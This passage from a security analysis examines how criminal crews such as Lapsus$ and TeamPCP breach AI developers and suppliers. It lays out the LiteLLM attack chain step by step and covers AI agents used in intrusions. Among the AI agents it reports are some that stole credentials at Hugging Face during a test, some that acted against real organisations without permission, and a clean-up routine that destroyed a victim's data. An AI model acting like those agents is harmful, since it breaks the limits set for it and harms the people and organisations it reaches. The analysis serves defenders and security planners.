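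The record of earlier thefts gives only a rough idea of how much data such groups can move. The Board's list mixes press reports, attackers' claims and victims' disclosures. According to one entry, attackers stole over 10 petabytes (10,000 TB) from a phone company. Copying that much at one gigabit per second would take about two and a half years, so the figure more likely describes what the attackers could reach than what they took. The largest release on the list is 190 GB of a technology company's source code, about a fifth of the size of a 1 TB model. But without an egress limit, copying another 810 GB at one gigabit per second would have taken less than two hours.

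### Where such attackers failed

The Board found that companies with several mature layers of defence either repelled the attackers completely or recovered quickly, with little long-term harm. These companies fixed known flaws promptly and practised their response plans. They also used app-based or token-based MFA and detected attacks quickly, which made some of them especially resilient. Expensive software for protecting individual computers did little to protect employees' accounts against social engineering.

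The difference between repelling an attack and recovering from one is crucial for model weights, because a company can reset stolen passwords and restore deleted servers from backups but cannot retrieve a copied model. One company that already monitored its systems noticed the intruders, disabled the affected tools and locked its code against changes. This was a sensible response to possible sabotage, but it would not have undone a theft. The Board counts both repelling an attack and recovering from one as resilience, so its findings support layered defences but don't show how often they would have stopped someone from copying a model.

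Lapsus$'s failed attempt to get into the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff is a closer parallel. The group had already got past the phone company's general defences, but extra protections on those accounts stopped it. A developer that guards its weights more strictly than the rest of its network hopes for the same result.

The evidence for this failure is fairly good, because it comes from screenshots that the attackers shared privately with each other and that Brian Krebs later reported on. The attackers had little reason to make up a failure. But Lapsus$ usually moved on quickly, so the episode does not show whether the protections would have withstood months of effort.

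### The attacks nobody counts

The Board sought out companies that had already disclosed an attack, and some known victims refused to take part. A company that blocked a suspicious login had no breach to disclose and may never have learned who was behind the attempt. Most failures are therefore missing from the record, which makes the attackers look more successful than they were.

The record also leaves out thefts that nobody noticed, so it makes these methods look less dangerous than they are. A crew that used stolen logins to copy a model for a private buyer would not announce the theft as Lapsus$ did, and the victim might never find out. When the intruder enters through a contractor, the victim may depend on that contractor to report the breach. The Board cites a survey in which only 34 per cent of respondents expected an outside supplier to tell them about a breach. More than half said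 they had suffered a breach in the previous year that began at a supplier.

These two gaps have opposite effects, but nobody knows how large either is, so there is no reason to think they cancel out. A developer therefore cannot use famous successes to estimate how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

The same problem affects the comparison between well-defended and poorly defended companies. The Board does not say how many companies were in each group, and a company that had defended itself well had more reason to talk about it. Companies that used stronger MFA may also have had larger security teams, which would have helped them in other ways. The conclusion about MFA is still credible because it is clear how hardware keys defeat fake sites and SIM swaps, but the comparison cannot show how much of the well-defended companies' success was due to MFA.

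### Assets that are harder to isolate

Most protections for weights work because weights are large and can stay in one place. A developer's other valuable assets usually lack at least one of these advantages.

| Asset | Where an intruder might find it | Would an egress limit help? | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Servers, and laptops if the developer allows it | Yes, if it covers every copy | Run and modify the model, given suitable hardware |
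| Training code | Code repositories and programmers' computers | Very little | Copy the methods or look for security flaws |
| Research ideas | Code, documents, chats and people's heads | No | Build better models, given enough computing power and skill |
| Credentials | Scripts, chats and browsers | No | Log in to other systems |
| Customer data | Databases and support tools | Only against bulk copying | Threaten to publish it, or use it to deceive customers |
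| Use of an unreleased model | Any account allowed to send it requests | No | Use its abilities until the developer blocks the account |

The code stolen from Microsoft shows how small a software project can be. The reported 37 GB covered more than 250 projects, an average of about 150 MB each. Under a limit of 1 GB a day, an attacker could copy out a project of that size in less than four hours. The limit often wouldn't apply, because programmers keep code on computers outside the protected environment.

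Research ideas can be smaller still. Thiergart noted that an important secret might be a couple of lines of code. In their 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that algorithmic insights have no natural "size defense". Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The mechanism is so compact that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. How hard an insight is to protect also depends on how many people need it for their work, where they record it, and whether outsiders can work it out from the finished product.

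Several of the report's 44 attack vectors would suit a group like Lapsus$, including social engineering, exposed credentials and bribery. The six specific to know-how include surveillance from inside or outside the building, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets. Lapsus$ would not have needed any of these, because the chat channels, shared documents and code repositories that it searched for passwords are also where an AI developer's researchers discuss and record their ideas. An intruder could find valuable research while still looking for a way to the weights.

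Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that stolen insights and stolen weights are valuable in different ways. Weights give a thief a finished model to run and adapt without further research. An insight can improve many later models, but only for someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A small extortion crew would have none of these, but it could still publish the insight or sell it to a company or state that had them. The two kinds of theft overlap, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

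The researchers recommend protecting insights by dividing knowledge into compartments, so that one person or stolen account can reveal only part of it. At ISL2, developers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, separate networks and a ban on personal devices for AI research. ISL4 is the first level to require two people for access to a developer's most sensitive insights, a control that Anthropic already reported for its weights in 2025. The researchers expect these restrictions to interfere with everyday work more than weight security does, because they apply to conversations and documents that staff use all day.

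Credentials and customer data are easier to reach from a support contractor's account than model weights are. A password or signing key takes up almost no space and may open systems that the contractor cannot enter. Support staff often need to see customers' information to help them, so an intruder who takes over a support account may already have access to the data they want. After an attack, one company the Board consulted enabled alerts that tell customers each time support staff open their information. These alerts help expose misuse, but they arrive after the intruder has seen the data.

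An intruder can benefit from an unreleased model without copying it. Anyone who takes over the account of an employee with access can query the model and save its answers, which are tiny compared with the weights. The developer can end this by closing the session, but it could not take back stolen weights. Internal AI tools can also expose more than the account should allow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might show restricted material to users without permission to see it. An intruder with one ordinary employee's login could then ask the assistant about projects that the employee cannot open.

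## Have similar attacks succeeded against AI companies since 2022?

Since 2022, intruders have used stolen credentials and poorly secured suppliers to get at some AI companies, and employees of others have copied their employers' secrets. No criminal group is publicly known to have broken into a frontier AI developer and copied its model weights. The breach most like the Okta intrusion happened in spring 2026 at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers.

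Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help improve AI models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. Like Okta's support contractor, Mercor held information that mattered to other companies, so one break-in could expose information about several competing developers.

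### From a security scanner to Mercor

The attack began with Trivy, a free program that checks software for known flaws. Programmers often set Trivy to run automatically whenever they build a new version of their software. The computers that run these builds usually hold passwords and access keys, which a tampered scanner can copy.

Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, published a timeline of the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system and took a privileged access token. Trivy's team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some that still worked. On 19 March, the attackers used those to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool to malicious code, so teams received it automatically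 without changing anything. The code ran before the genuine scan, which then produced the results users expected.

LiteLLM, a free library that connects software to AI services, ran Trivy in its build process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies Trivy as the attackers' probable way in. On 24 March, the attackers bypassed the project's normal release process and uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public collection from which Python programmers install libraries. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. On computers that installed either version, malware searched for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged version were not affected, because it installs fixed versions of its components and so did not fetch the malicious ones.

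Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which the company sent to its experts on 25 June, traces the breach to this malware. The attack reached Mercor through two software projects, and Mercor's clients were a further step away, whereas the 2022 attack reached Okta's support tools through one contractor. None of the published accounts mentions a bribe or a call to a help desk.

### TeamPCP and the people using the Lapsus$ name

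A group called TeamPCP probably poisoned both Trivy and LiteLLM. The malware in Trivy contains the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua Security warns that somebody else could have planted the label to mislead investigators, but considers TeamPCP's involvement plausible because the malware resembles the group's earlier tools. People using the name Lapsus$ later claimed to have Mercor's data, and they posted samples on their website.

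Nobody has published how credentials or data passed between the two. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, relays a report that the intruders entered Mercor with a stolen login for Tailscale, a VPN service. The LiteLLM malware could have collected such a login, and TeamPCP could then have sold it, shared it or used it itself. According to Nolan, researchers at the security company Wiz believed that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$ and with ransomware groups. A handover is therefore plausible, but it is unclear who logged in. If the report about Tailscale is right, the last step was an identity attack much like those of 2022.

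Wiz also investigated how TeamPCP used stolen keys elsewhere. According to Hartman's summary of the findings, the group ran a free program called TruffleHog to see which keys still worked, and began exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours. It gave the resources it used there conspicuous names such as "massive-exfil". Like Lapsus$ in 2022, TeamPCP used a freely available tool and made little effort to hide.

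This division of labour makes the attack hard to rank. TeamPCP took about four weeks to get from Trivy's token to LiteLLM's users. The published accounts mention a misconfiguration and stolen credentials but no zero-day. The attackers also showed skill, for instance by copying the authors and dates of genuine changes to disguise their own. Nobody has published the group's size or budget, but the work looks like a strong OC2 operation or a modest OC3 one.

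Whoever logged in at Mercor needed much less. To use invented figures, if an operation costs $100,000 and yields working logins at 1,000 companies, each login costs $100, which even an amateur can afford. In that case, a crew with an OC1 budget could start with access that a much stronger operation had obtained. Experts at RAND's 2026 workshop considered attacks through compromised software suppliers feasible even at OC1, which is consistent with this.

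The attackers may have stolen a very large number of credentials. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported in August that the attack had affected more than 2,500 organisations. Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* explains that CloudSEK, the security company behind the figure, calls it reconstructed exposure, not proof that any given organisation was breached. The malicious code was on PyPI for 40 minutes, but 24 Kanal (2026) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that some of the stolen keys still worked almost five months later.

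A state may also have used credentials that TeamPCP, a criminal group, stole. At the end of March, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library. Google and the security company Elastic attributed that attack to a suspected North Korean group. Hartman notes that the attackers used a maintainer's access token of exactly the type TeamPCP's malware collects, although nobody had established where they got it.

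### What Mercor and its clients confirmed

Mercor confirmed within days of the Lapsus$ claim that it was one of thousands of companies the LiteLLM attack had affected. It did not answer Nolan's questions about Lapsus$. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* also reports no immediate answer from the company.

The people using the Lapsus$ name claimed to have about 4 TB of Mercor's data: 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and roughly 3 TB of video interviews and identity documents. Their samples appeared to include Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the group had some of Mercor's data, but they are weak evidence of the total. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the 4 TB as Mercor's own finding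 but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers, so it is safer to treat the figure as a claim.

Mercor (2026) investigated the breach with the security firms Mandiant and Latacora and published its conclusions in June. It said that the breach had affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraud using their data. A lawsuit filed on 1 April had put the number of people affected at more than 40,000. The two accounts are compatible, because 40,000 is less than 1 per cent of five million.

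AI developers had more reason to worry about what Mercor knew of their methods. The Next Web, citing Wired, says the breach may have exposed how Mercor's clients select data, instruct people to label it, and train their models. A competitor could use such information without seeing the weights. teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* describes Mercor's notice as covering sensitive personal data of clients and customers, which is a different kind of loss. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, stressed in April that outsiders did not know how much training data or how many trade secrets had leaked.

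The clients' reactions do not establish whether their secrets were stolen. Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor indefinitely but made no public statement. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects, and Anthropic made no public comment. Pausing is a sensible precaution for a client that doesn't yet know what the thieves took, so Meta's decision is weak evidence that its secrets were stolen.

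The attackers' own claims about selling the data are even weaker evidence. In April they allegedly asked $1 million for non-exclusive use of it. Kannegieter notes that Mercor pays its contractors more than that every day to produce such material. *Хакерская группировка из «Троицы Хаоса» заработала достаточно денег и вышла из игры*, from the Russian news site Lenta.ru, describes a farewell that the group published on its website in July. The group said that it had already sold all of Mercor's data to Chinese companies and would sell it once more, to a single buyer, for $150,000. It also boasted of many seven-figure ransoms. Nobody has independently confirmed any of this.

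The farewell lists personal information, face videos and voice recordings, but does not mention developers' training methods. The group may not have had any, or may not have recognised them in 4 TB of files. It may have lowered the price because it had struggled to find buyers, or because it had already sold the data and wanted a little more for it.

### Is this the Lapsus$ of 2022?

The Cyber Safety Review Board found no sign of Lapsus$ after September 2022. Lenta.ru writes that a core of the group survived the arrests, but that nobody knows for certain whether it carried out any attacks between autumn 2022 and early 2025.

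Like Lapsus$ in 2022, the people who claimed the Mercor breach wanted source code, published samples to put pressure on the victim, and mocked the investigators. But anyone who had read about Lapsus$ could copy these methods, and a famous name makes an extortion threat more frightening. A British court had sent one of the group's alleged leaders to a secure hospital in December 2023, and according to Lenta.ru he moved to a prison only days before the farewell, so any continuity probably depended on other people. Lenta.ru names no shared members, servers or accounts linking the two groups.

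The Mercor case is therefore poor evidence about what the teenagers of 2022 went on to do. Whether the same people were involved matters less for an attacker tier model, because RAND ranks operations rather than group names. For a developer, the revival of the name is a reason not to relax its defenses after arrests, since the methods are public and new people can use them.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

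In October 2026, somebody published another malicious version of LiteLLM. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, describes the attacker as unidentified, so there is no basis for blaming TeamPCP or Lapsus$. The steps are nevertheless familiar. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

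1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. It removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but never did so.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter that system and took an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code.
3. With the owner's powers, the attacker ran programs that collected more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.
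4. The attacker tried to get a change to the release system approved and failed, then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.
5. On 21 October, the attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

GitHub had issued the owner's token after an MFA check, so it did not require the attacker to pass a second check. Lapsus$ had used stolen session tokens in the same way.

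The release should also have needed approval from a special account that works only on a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. Wang concedes that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. Two-person approval for access to model weights has the same weakness. The restrictions on the release system did force the attacker to use a method that was easier to notice.

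PyPI offered the malicious version for less than two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but there were probably fewer victims because automated systems often download a library repeatedly. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach. The attacker had looked mainly for keys to AI services inside LiteLLM, too. These keys let a thief run a model at someone else's expense, but not copy its weights.

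One competent person could plausibly have done all this in the 11 days between the first entry and the release, which would make it an OC2 operation. Wang's account comes from the victim, two days after the attack, and the company admits that some of its earlier updates were wrong. But the account is credible because it reflects badly on the company. Both Trivy's team and LiteLLM had known about a leaked credential before the main attack, and neither cut off all the access it gave. Doing so would probably have stopped both attacks and taken little effort.

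### Intrusions that affected OpenAI and Anthropic

Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its AI technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which reported the intrusion in July 2024, said that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, and that executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

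OpenAI has not publicly explained how the intruder got in, so the case is not a proven identity attack. It still shows that a developer can lose research ideas while its weights stay safe. If the executives were right about the culprit, someone with modest resources accessed a kind of information that RAND later judged to need its own security levels.

In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that attackers had broken into Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for programmers. Mixpanel had detected a phishing campaign by text message. The attackers exported the names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers of some OpenAI customers. OpenAI said the attackers had obtained no passwords, access keys or conversations with its models, and it stopped using Mixpanel. The attack closely followed the Lapsus$ pattern up to the point of entry, but Mixpanel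 held little of value to someone trying to steal a model. The stolen details would mainly help make phishing messages more convincing.

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its ability to conduct cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. If the report was accurate, outsiders were able to use one of the most closely guarded models of its time without access to its weights.

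The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is an exception to this pattern because no criminal crew was behind it. OpenAI's own AI agents broke in during a test, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. A lawsuit alleges that the agents stole credentials and reached parts of the platform's production systems.

### Employees and trusted recipients

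The clearest case of insider theft is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. From 2022 to 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account while building ties with technology companies in China. To avoid detection, he copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train and run large AI models. A US jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

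xAI made a similar accusation in August 2025 against Xuechen Li, a former engineer. Its lawsuit alleged that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A company's complaint gives only one side of such a dispute, and its allegations are much weaker evidence than a conviction.

RAND would place both men's alleged conduct at OC3 because they had insider access. Neither case involves a crew that bribed an employee, so they do not test the low score RAND gave small operators for bribery. But Ding needed no hacking tools to take the files, which he uploaded over many months, and an outsider who bribed an engineer in his position could have asked for the same documents.

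Weights have leaked too, but through people who already had copies. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral AI confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked the weights of an older model. Neither leak required a break-in, so both are weak evidence about the risk to a model that never leaves its developer's servers.

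### How Scattered Spider and its allies continued

Others kept using Lapsus$'s methods while the group was silent. Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young English speakers, became known for phoning help desks and posing as employees. Press reports traced its 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts to such a call. A 2025 campaign used similar calls against customers of Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records. The callers persuaded employees to approve a connection to a malicious application, which then downloaded the records.

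According to Lenta.ru, people using the Lapsus$ name joined Scattered Spider and another group, ShinyHunters, in 2025 to form Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. The alliance claimed to have stolen a billion customer records from Salesforce, and later broke up. The campaign's success shows that help-desk deception and malicious approvals still worked against large companies three years after the Okta breach.

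Evidence of successful attacks on AI companies is weaker. Lenta.ru names Mistral AI alongside Mercor as a victim of the revived Lapsus$ in the first half of 2026, but gives no details and cites no confirmation. Hartman lists a claimed attack on Databricks, a data and AI company, which was investigating but had not confirmed a breach by 1 April. Neither claim has enough support to count as a successful attack.

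### What could remain hidden

The public learned of these cases in ways that a careful thief could have avoided. The people using the Lapsus$ name announced the Mercor breach themselves. LiteLLM's second intruder had been inside for 11 days before the malicious release exposed the intrusion, and might have stayed longer by only reading data. OpenAI told its employees about the forum intrusion in April 2023, but the public didn't learn of it until July 2024.

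The absence of public reports is therefore more reassuring if thefts are likely to become public. If k thefts of weights have occurred, and each independently has probability d of becoming public, the chance that all have stayed hidden is (1 − d)ᵏ. If d is 40 per cent, a single theft stays hidden 60 per cent of the time, but five all stay hidden only about 8 per cent of the time. If d is 10 per cent, five all stay hidden about 59 per cent of the time. Nobody knows d, and it surely differs between thieves.

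d should be high for a crew that behaves as Lapsus$ did in 2022, because it would announce its thefts and often publish the data. The absence of stolen frontier weights on the internet is fairly good evidence that no such crew has taken and released them. It is much weaker evidence that no crew has stolen weights and quietly sold them to one buyer, and weaker still that no state has stolen them. As with the 2022 attacks, a success rate can't be calculated from the known cases.

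The table sets out the cases with enough public detail to compare.

| Case | Entry route | Attacker's apparent resources | What the attacker reached | Weights involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Employee acting alone | One insider with ties to Chinese companies | Files on AI chips and software | Not in the public account |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Not public | Executives suspected a private individual | Internal discussions of AI designs | No, according to press reports |
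| Meta and Mistral AI, leaks of 2023 and 2024 | People with authorised copies | No break-in needed | Models shared with researchers or a customer | Yes |
| xAI, 2025 | Employee acting alone, as alleged | One insider | Confidential material about Grok, as alleged | Not established |
| OpenAI customers, 2025 | Phishing at the supplier Mixpanel | Unknown | Names, email addresses and other account details | No |
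| Mercor, 2026 | Malware in LiteLLM, then reportedly a stolen login | TeamPCP: strong OC2 or modest OC3; the people using the Lapsus$ name: unknown | Experts' personal data; source code and much more, as claimed | No evidence |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Vendor's environment, as reported | Small group of unauthorised users | Use of a restricted model | No evidence |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unrevoked key, then stolen access tokens | Unidentified; feasible at OC2 | LiteLLM's code and releases, and users' credentials | No evidence |

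## Do AI tools let a small crew act above its tier?

RAND's scale counts people, weeks and dollars because these usually limit what an attack can achieve. An AI agent, a model that pursues a goal by running commands and responding to the results, can do some of the work of a bigger team, so a crew that uses one well could be more capable than its size and budget suggest. Intrusions and tests from 2026 support this mainly for one part of an attack, spreading through a network after getting in.

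### Nine Mexican agencies

The best-documented case ran from December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* summarises the findings of the security company Gambit Security. According to Gambit, a small group broke into nine Mexican government agencies with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The attackers wrote more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands. Claude generated and ran about 75 per cent of the remote activity. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a single unknown user, so the size of the crew is uncertain.

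Gambit sells security services and benefits from alarming findings, but others have confirmed part of its account. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes a server that the attackers accidentally left exposed, which held their conversations with the agent. The conversations show that the attackers compromised six Mexican government entities between 27 December and 4 January. Trend Micro is also a vendor, but it had been tracking the campaign itself and matched the technical traces it found to the published ones. Anthropic and OpenAI banned accounts, although OpenAI said its tools had refused the attackers' requests, which is hard to reconcile with the role Gambit says those tools played.

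Among the alleged victims, the tax authority and the electoral institute told Bloomberg they had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied suffering one. In December the Mexican government had announced an investigation into a possible incident involving public institutions' databases, but heise online's *Claude* notes that it is unclear whether this is connected to the alleged breaches. The evidence for six AI-assisted intrusions is therefore good, but the figures of nine agencies and 75 per cent depend on Gambit.

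By RAND's criteria this looks like OC2 work, with one person or a few spending little more than a week per agency on average. At Gambit's request, Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion into a water utility in Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, its report, finds that the attacker used well-known techniques but carried them out unusually fast. Claude turned a basic system for controlling hacked computers into a professional one within two days. It also recognised a gateway to the utility's industrial equipment, although the attacker showed no expertise with such equipment. The attempt to guess the gateway's password failed.

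If the model's 75 per cent share of the remote activity was also its share of the labour, and directing it took no time, one person could do the work of four (1 ÷ 0.25), which is still fewer than the ten professionals in OC3. The true figure could be lower, because Trend Micro saw the operator interrupt and correct the agent. It could also be higher, because the attackers used AI for work that a small crew might have skipped. They ran data from 305 servers through a GPT model and got 2,597 reports on what they had stolen. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers like Lapsus$ sometimes missed the most valuable data, and this kind of sorting would make that less likely.

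### Ransomware and stolen credit cards

In August 2026, Gambit reported that a ransomware group called Aurora, or Aur0ra, had used an agent in the programming tool Cursor against ten victims that spring. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the attackers gave the agent credentials or existing access, and that most of its commands failed on the first attempt. Satter (2026) read part of the chat logs for *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* and identified six victims, but could not establish how much the agent had helped. Gambit's Eyal Sela guessed that it made the attackers 30 to 50 per cent faster, which would let one person do the work of at most one and a half.

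The security company Sophos later recovered more of the group's files. It found that agents gained administrative control in some victims' networks, and that three of those victims later appeared on the group's leak site, according to *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026). People still did the initial break-ins and launched the ransomware.

A campaign against online retailers suggests a much larger effect. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes an operator who ran freely available agents almost unattended. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree. Gambit estimates that the models cost $12,000 to $18,000 over seven weeks. That total is slightly above the OC2 budget, but it amounts to only a few dollars to a few tens of dollars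 per target. The report is interim, and where Gambit could not check a compromise directly, it relied partly on the agents' own claims and logs.

At $25 a target, an amateur with $1,000 can attack 40 companies. Each attack still counts as OC1 by cost, but the chance that at least one succeeds grows with every attempt. Similar persistence made Lapsus$ dangerous, and here it takes far less human effort. Online shops are probably much easier targets than the servers that hold a frontier model, so the success rate against them doesn't apply to AI developers.

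### A simulated network with no defenders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what AI agents can do under controlled conditions. One test is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the aim is to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

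AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 completed steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

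The attack starts inside the network, so it doesn't test whether an agent could get past MFA or talk a help desk into resetting a password. The network also has no security team, no software that blocks intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. If a company had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each step, an agent that never made a technical mistake would finish all 32 steps about 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²). With a 2 per cent chance per step, it would finish about 52 per cent of the time. The 5 and 2 per cent figures are invented, but Microsoft did cut Lapsus$ off partway through an intrusion. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It was planning tests with active defences, but no post title on its blog up to late October mentioned results from one.

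Models have also improved since the spring. The security firm Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges built around real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Which attack vectors change

The table compares RAND's 2024 scores with the evidence from these cases and tests. The last column is a judgement, because nobody has repeated RAND's scoring for crews that use AI agents.

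| Attack vector | RAND's scores for OC1, OC2 and OC3 | Evidence on AI tools | Likely help to a small crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2, 3, 5 | Agents spread through networks in Mexico, in Aurora's attacks and in AISI's test | Large |
| Exploitation of exposed credentials | 3, 3, 4 | Agents quickly found passwords in code, settings and logs, according to Trend Micro | Large |
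| Individual zero-days | 1, 2, 4 | Models find and exploit flaws in tests; the Mexican intrusions relied on known techniques | Growing, but less proven |
| Social engineering | 3, 4, 5 | Experiments with AI-written emails and cloned voices | More attempts; better quality for unskilled attackers |
| Bribing staff | 1, 1, 4 | No bribery in these cases | Small |

The evidence is strongest that an amateur with a stolen login can now do much of what used to take a competent professional. It is weaker for a rise from OC2 to OC3. Ten professionals working for three months put in about 5,000 hours, while AISI's 32-step attack represents 20 hours of work. An agent might bring a lone professional close to a syndicate at spreading through a poorly defended network without helping them recruit an insider. RAND's ranks are cumulative, so the crew would not fully belong to OC3, but a planner who looked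 only at its headcount would still underestimate it.

For an AI developer, the main danger is that a group as good at getting logins as Lapsus$ would also have such an agent. Once Lapsus$ had a login, it had to search chats, documents and code for passwords to other systems. An agent could read everything the account can open far faster than a few teenagers could. It would still face any egress limit on the weights and any requirement that a second person approve access. Trend Micro also saw AI-assisted attackers fail when victims' systems were configured well enough to leave the agent no route to other machines.

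Agents can also make a crew less discreet. In the retail campaign, an agent's clean-up routine destroyed a victim's data. In AISI's own exercise, which covered seven models and 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. A thief who wanted to copy a model quietly would have good reason to supervise such an agent closely.

### Emails, voices and volume

AI can also help with impersonation, though Lapsus$ needed less help there. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people. About 54 per cent of those sent fully automated, personalised messages clicked the link, the same share as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for generic phishing emails. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment can't show whether AI or the experts were better, but it suggests that an unskilled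 attacker can now get messages of roughly expert quality at little cost.

Click rates depend heavily on the message and the audience. When Reuters and Heiding tested chatbot-written scam emails on 108 older volunteers in 2025, about 11 per cent clicked. Neither experiment measured how often the emails would yield a working login at a company with trained staff, which is what an intruder needs.

Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 per cent of the time, and correctly identified AI voices as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. The listeners heard short recordings, so the study doesn't show how well a clone would work in a live call with a suspicious colleague.

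A cloned voice may help less at an outsourced help desk, where staff rarely know employees' voices, than in a call to a colleague who has to approve access to model weights. Lapsus$ already had callers who sounded like native English speakers. AI would let a similar group call in other languages or target many help desks at once.

RAND's scores for social engineering were already high, so better messages can raise them only a little for capable crews. The number of operations could matter more, because RAND scores a single operation and a crew can now run many.

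### What providers and defenders can do

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and ban the people responsible. In the Mexican case, the companies seem to have banned the attackers only after Gambit alerted them, and by then the attackers had taken the data. Anthropic's newer models refused the retail operator's requests, so the operator used an older one and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

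Open-weight models limit what bans can achieve, because a provider can't monitor or cut off somebody who runs a private copy. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. One run of the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, so an amateur's budget would cover 21 attempts. But GLM-5.2 typically stalled after step 11, and AISI warned that open models might not repeat the recent jump in ability as quickly. With stolen frontier weights, a crew would have the newest abilities without that delay, and no provider could ban it.

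Defenders can use the same models. AISI used several to test its own research platform, and every one found weaknesses worth fixing. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity during the exercise. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes how the British government is also trying frontier models in its own cyber defence, partly because tests on artificial networks reveal little about real ones.

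Sophos concluded that patching promptly, phishing-resistant MFA and monitoring still work against AI-assisted attackers if defenders respond quickly. Sela reports that the retail campaign's agents usually needed less than a day to get in, and often only a few hours. In 2022 Okta suspended a support engineer's account 70 minutes after an alert, which might still be fast enough. Okta then waited two months for its contractor's full report, and a delay that long would give an agent time to search everything the stolen account could open.

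## How could tier models and defences account for such attackers?

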